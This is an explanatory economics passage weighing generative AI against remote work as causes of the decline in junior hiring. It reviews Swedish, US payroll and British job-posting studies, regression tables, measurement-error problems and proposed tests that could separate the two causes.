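The Swedish employment records are the best evidence for a separate, later effect. They cover the whole workforce, and Lodefalk and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs within the same employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs began to fall relative to less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, and the decline accelerated in 2024. By early 2025, their relative employment was 5.5 percent lower, while that of workers over 50 was 1.3 percent higher. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had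 been rising relative to less exposed jobs before the release, so extending that trend would make the later fall look larger.

The American payroll data give a similar date when workers are compared within firms. In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI could then account for less of the total decline, but the timing of the remaining part fits the speed of business adoption much better. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth has shrunk since February, which weakens this evidence.

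Frank and colleagues used unemployment claims data that end in October 2025, before firms could use the more capable AI agents of 2026. They describe their result as a statement about the past, not a forecast. If the newer agents replace experienced staff as well as reducing entry-level hiring, claims should rise again in computing, office and financial work, even as interest rates fall. Claims may change little if the agents mainly reduce entry-level hiring.

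## Remote work as a rival explanation

Language models can help with much of the work that people can do from home, so comparing exposed and unexposed occupations also roughly compares jobs that can and can't be done remotely. Working from home rose from 5 percent of American workdays in 2019 to over 60 percent during the pandemic, and was still at 25 percent in May 2026, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post by the economist David Deming in the newsletter Forked Lightning. Because remote work has lasted, researchers can't rule it out by waiting for its effect to fade, as they might with a rise in interest rates.

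Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work better predicts the decline in early-career hiring that studies of AI exposure have attributed to AI.

### Why remote work might hurt beginners

Firms hire beginners partly for what they will be able to do later. Remote work can make this investment less attractive because beginners may learn more slowly at home and take up more of their seniors' time. In simplified form, Lambert and Schindler's model is:

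value of a junior = (yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) / (discount rate + promotion rate + leaving rate)

junior share of hires = 1 / (1 + value of a senior / value of a junior)

The second formula assumes that juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit. Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, a junior brings in a surplus of $5,000 a year, a quarter of juniors become seniors each year, and the discount and leaving rates add to 0.25. A junior is then worth (5,000 + 25,000) / 0.5 = $60,000, and juniors make up 37.5 percent of hires. If remote work cuts the promotion rate to 0.15, a junior is worth $50,000 and the share falls to 33 percent. If each junior also costs another $4,000 a year to supervise, the share falls to 29 percent.

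Some direct evidence supports this mechanism. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that sitting near co-workers raised the feedback that engineers received by 18.3 percent. Senior engineers wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), the same economists estimate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates.

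### Separate and joint estimates

Lambert and Schindler use 243 million new hires from Revelio's online CVs and 407 million Lightcast job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They measure the share of hires that go to juniors and the share of postings that ask for no more than three years' experience. They use the 2023 score for AI exposure. They measure remote-work exposure as the share of an occupation's postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work at least one day a week.

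Their "junior" category covers the bottom two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which made up 67 percent of American hires in 2019, so it includes many people who aren't new graduates.

Exposure to generative AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations, and each predicts a similar decline when used alone. By 2025, a difference of two standard deviations in either measure was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires and about 3 points in the share of ads asking for little experience. The 5-point fall means that about one in 20 hires went to a senior instead of a junior. For remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the gap between carpenters and financial analysts.

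The next table gives the average change from 2017–19 to 2023–25, in percentage points per standard deviation. The joint estimates include both measures in the same regression.

| Outcome and unit | Remote work alone | AI alone | Remote work, joint | AI, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.34 | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Junior hires, by firm and broad occupation | −1.88 | −1.59 | −1.57 | −0.45 |
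| Ads asking little experience, by state and occupation | −1.04 | −0.63 | −1.12 | +0.11 |
| Ads asking little experience, by firm and broad occupation | −1.29 | −1.03 | −1.17 | −0.15 |

All the remote-work estimates are statistically significant, while none of the joint AI estimates are. The joint AI estimates are close to zero and fairly precise for ads, but much less precise for hires. The 95 percent confidence interval around the hires estimate of −0.41 runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, so AI could still have most of the effect it appeared to have when estimated alone.

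### Why the two are hard to separate

When a regression leaves out remote work, the AI estimate picks up part of its effect:

AI estimate alone = AI's own effect + correlation × remote work's effect

The published diagnostics imply a correlation of about 0.66 in the weighted data for states and occupations. The formula then gives −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) = −1.35, almost exactly the −1.34 in the table.

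A correlation of this size makes the standard errors only about a third larger than if the measures were unrelated. A bigger problem is that the joint estimates depend heavily on occupations where the two measures disagree, such as lawyers, who rank higher on remote work than on AI exposure, and receptionists, who rank higher on AI exposure. These two jobs also differ in pay, education and career structure, any of which could affect junior hiring.

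The estimates for hires within firms depend especially on clerical jobs. Lambert and Schindler repeat the analysis leaving out one broad occupation group at a time, and remote work stays significant in every case. But without office and administrative support, the AI estimate for these hires grows from −0.45 to −1.03 and becomes significant, while the remote-work estimate shrinks from −1.57 to −1.14, making the two nearly equal. The results for ads hardly change.

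One possible reason is that a junior share, like a posting share, may not reflect a fall in the total. If AI led firms to hire half as many receptionists at every level, the junior share would not change. Lambert and Schindler say their findings concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on employment.

### What measurement error does

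Random error in one of two correlated measures shrinks that measure's estimated effect and shifts part of it to the other measure. If AI causes the whole decline but the AI score is noisy, remote-work exposure can help predict which jobs are truly exposed to AI, so part of AI's effect shows up in the remote-work estimate.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulated data in which AI lowered the junior share of hires by 1.83 points and remote work had no effect. When noise made up half the variance of the AI score, the typical estimates were −0.93 for AI and −0.79 for remote work. Their reported misattribution rate of 4.8 percent counts only cases where the remote-work estimate was at least three times as large as AI's and was the only significant one. Noise of this size would routinely produce a large false estimate for remote work.

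It would rarely produce a result as lopsided as the real one, though. For a pure AI effect to show up as −1.42 for remote work and −0.41 for AI, about nine-tenths of the AI score's variance would have to be random noise, which seems implausible even for a score with this many problems. A real effect of remote work combined with an underestimated effect of AI would need much less noise.

The same problem can arise with the remote-work measure. The main measure records what employers offered in their ads, whereas the AI score is a prediction from 2023. Lambert and Schindler also tried an older rating of which jobs people *could* do from home. They combined each remote-work measure with three AI measures and two ways of grouping the data, which gave six estimates for hires. AI had a significant negative effect in one of the six estimates that used the measure from ads and in five of the six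 that used the older rating, though one of those five was only marginally significant. Remote work had a significant negative effect in all twelve.

The evidence that remote work matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI doesn't. The older rating may be noisier, in which case an effect of remote work is being attributed to AI. But the measure from ads may also reflect other characteristics of employers who offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, such as fast growth during the pandemic.

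Lambert and Schindler used the three AI measures to correct one another's errors, but the results were inconclusive. The AI estimate for hires was −0.81, −0.10 or −2.64, depending on which measure they corrected. Only the last was significant, and remote work was not significant in that version. The method assumes that errors in the different scores are unrelated, which is doubtful for scores that share task lists and assumptions about AI.

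### British job postings

Henseke and colleagues found a similar problem in the total number of British job ads. They matched their nine sets of AI ratings to official counts of online ads by occupation, local area and quarter. They then used a regression to compare occupations within the same major group, such as professional jobs, while allowing for different trends in each region.

After 2022, new postings fell by 8.4 percent for every thirty percentile points of exposure, relative to the third quarter of 2022. The fall was significant with each of the nine raters' scores. But a larger decline had already happened before ChatGPT. In 2017–19, the gap in favour of more exposed occupations was 0.24 to 0.31 log points above its level just before ChatGPT, and it had fallen to about that level by the third quarter of 2020. The decline after 2022 was 0.147 log points on the same scale.

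The researchers then added teleworkability, measured as the share of an occupation's full-time workers who mainly worked from home in 2021–22. Its correlation with AI exposure is 0.82. They let the link between teleworkability and postings differ across four periods, to allow for a boom and slump specific to remote-capable jobs.

| Estimate for new postings after 2022, in log points | Pooled estimate | Results from the nine raters |
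| --- | --- | --- |
| Without teleworkability | −0.137 | All negative and significant |
| With teleworkability | +0.094 (not significant) | Seven positive and significant, two slightly negative |

With the control for remote work, a researcher who used only one rater could have reported practically no effect or a rise of as much as 0.167 log points, depending on the rater. Differences between raters account for 98 percent of the pooled estimate's variance.

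The choice of rater matters so much here because controlling for teleworkability removes most of the variation the raters agree on. Teleworkability has a correlation of 0.82 with exposure, so it explains about two-thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82² = 0.67). If a tenth of the original variation in a rater's scores is error unrelated to teleworkability, that error makes up about 30 percent of the variation left after the control (0.10 / 0.33).

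The positive estimates are therefore poor evidence that AI increased hiring. They mean that, among British occupations with similar levels of home working, the more exposed ones did no worse after 2022 and perhaps somewhat better. This undermines the claim that AI caused the original 8.4 percent fall, but it doesn't establish that remote work did.

Lambert and Schindler's mechanism explains this result less well than it explains their own. If remote work makes juniors more expensive to train, firms should hire more seniors in their place, and total postings needn't fall much. Teleworkability may instead be a proxy for something broader, such as a hiring boom in office jobs during the pandemic and the correction that followed. It could even be a proxy for exposure to AI, since both remote work and language models suit work done on a computer. Controlling for teleworkability would then remove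 part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

### The opposite result in payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's comparison by state and occupation using ADP payroll records and got nearly the opposite result. With remote work held constant, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a 1.52-point fall in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025. The estimate for remote work was +0.59, but it was only marginally significant.

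The Stanford appendix attributes the difference to the samples, since the regressions are the same. But according to a footnote in the paper, the outcome isn't quite the same. The payroll study defines juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler define them by the level of the job and the worker's history. If a 45-year-old takes an entry-level job that would once have gone to a graduate, the share of young hires falls but the share of entry-level jobs doesn't, so the two results could both be correct.

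The payroll estimate also depends on the base year. In the joint regression, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 relative to 2019, so 2019 seems to have been an unusually good year for juniors in exposed jobs. Measured from 2018, the fall by 2025 would be about 0.93 points instead of 1.52. The estimate for 2022, also relative to 2019, is −0.64, and ChatGPT came out only near the end of that year.

Stanford researchers earlier found losses in exposed jobs that can't be done from home and in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Remote work alone also doesn't easily explain these losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the fact that losses are concentrated among young workers as further evidence against a remote-work explanation, but if remote work makes training harder, it should hurt beginners most.

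### Remote work and AI in sequence

In his reply to Lambert and Schindler, Deming accepts that remote work explains the early decline better than AI does. The junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, and only 5.4 percent of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024. But he argues that remote work prepared junior jobs for AI, and he rejects treating the two as competing causes.

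Before the pandemic, graduates in entry-level office jobs did routine work, such as building spreadsheets and slides, and learned the business from colleagues sitting nearby. Remote work weakened this informal training. It also let firms recruit experienced people from much further away, which gave them less reason to train graduates.

At the same time, firms had to move instructions and decisions from in-person conversations into support tickets, shared documents and chat threads. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which put all kinds of cargo into standard-sized boxes that machines could move. Once routine office work existed as digital records, AI could take over more of it. He cites a study in which Gregor Schubert found that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI.

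If Deming is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of the decline each cause explains. Suppose remote work alone would eliminate 5 of every 100 junior jobs and AI alone would eliminate 3, but together they eliminate 12. The extra 4 losses happen only when both causes are present, so no regression can assign them to just one.

Some of Lambert and Schindler's regressions include an interaction between the two exposures, which allows a rough test of this idea. If remote work made AI more damaging to juniors, the interaction should be negative. For hires by state and occupation it is +0.66 and significant, so occupations with high exposure to both lost less than the separate effects would suggest. The other three interactions are close to zero. This is weak evidence against Deming's account, because he describes a sequence of changes inside firms and the test uses fixed scores for occupations.

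### Evidence that could separate them

The two explanations make different predictions about firms that have adopted only one of the technologies, and about what happens when remote work changes.

| Situation | If remote work is the main cause | If AI is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses AI but kept its staff on site | Junior hiring holds up | Junior hiring falls |
| Firm works remotely but doesn't use AI | Junior hiring falls | Junior hiring holds up |
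| Firm brings its staff back to the office | Junior hiring recovers | Little recovery |
| Remote work is stable while AI use grows | The gap levels off | The gap widens |

Lambert and Schindler provide part of the data for the first two rows. They compared firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 with firms that didn't, after matching them on both exposure measures. The junior share of hires fell by 1.28 percentage points more at the remote firms, and the share of ads asking for little experience fell by 1.33 percentage points more. Because the comparison uses what firms did, it avoids some of the problems with occupational scores. But if firms that went remote were also quicker to adopt AI, as Schubert's study suggests, AI could explain some of these differences.

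Lambert and Schindler say that no comparable measure of AI adoption exists at the scale they need. Hosseini and Lichtinger used American job ads to compile a list of firms that recruited people to install AI, which could fill part of the gap. Researchers could sort those firms by whether they had also gone remote, and check whether junior hiring fell at the ones that had stayed on site.

Researchers could use return-to-office orders to test the third row, particularly if they could follow the same firm before and after an order. But the firms that issue these orders aren't a random sample, and some may issue them because they want people to leave. A change that a firm didn't choose, such as the end of an office lease, would be better evidence.

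The fourth row depends on time. The share of ads offering remote work has been broadly stable since 2022, but the decline that remote-work exposure predicts was larger in 2025 than its average for 2023–25. Firms may be adjusting slowly to a permanent change, or AI may have begun to affect the same jobs. Deming considers the 2025 release of the programming agent Claude Code a much better starting point for studying AI's effects than the release of ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they contain little evidence about how agents have affected junior hiring.
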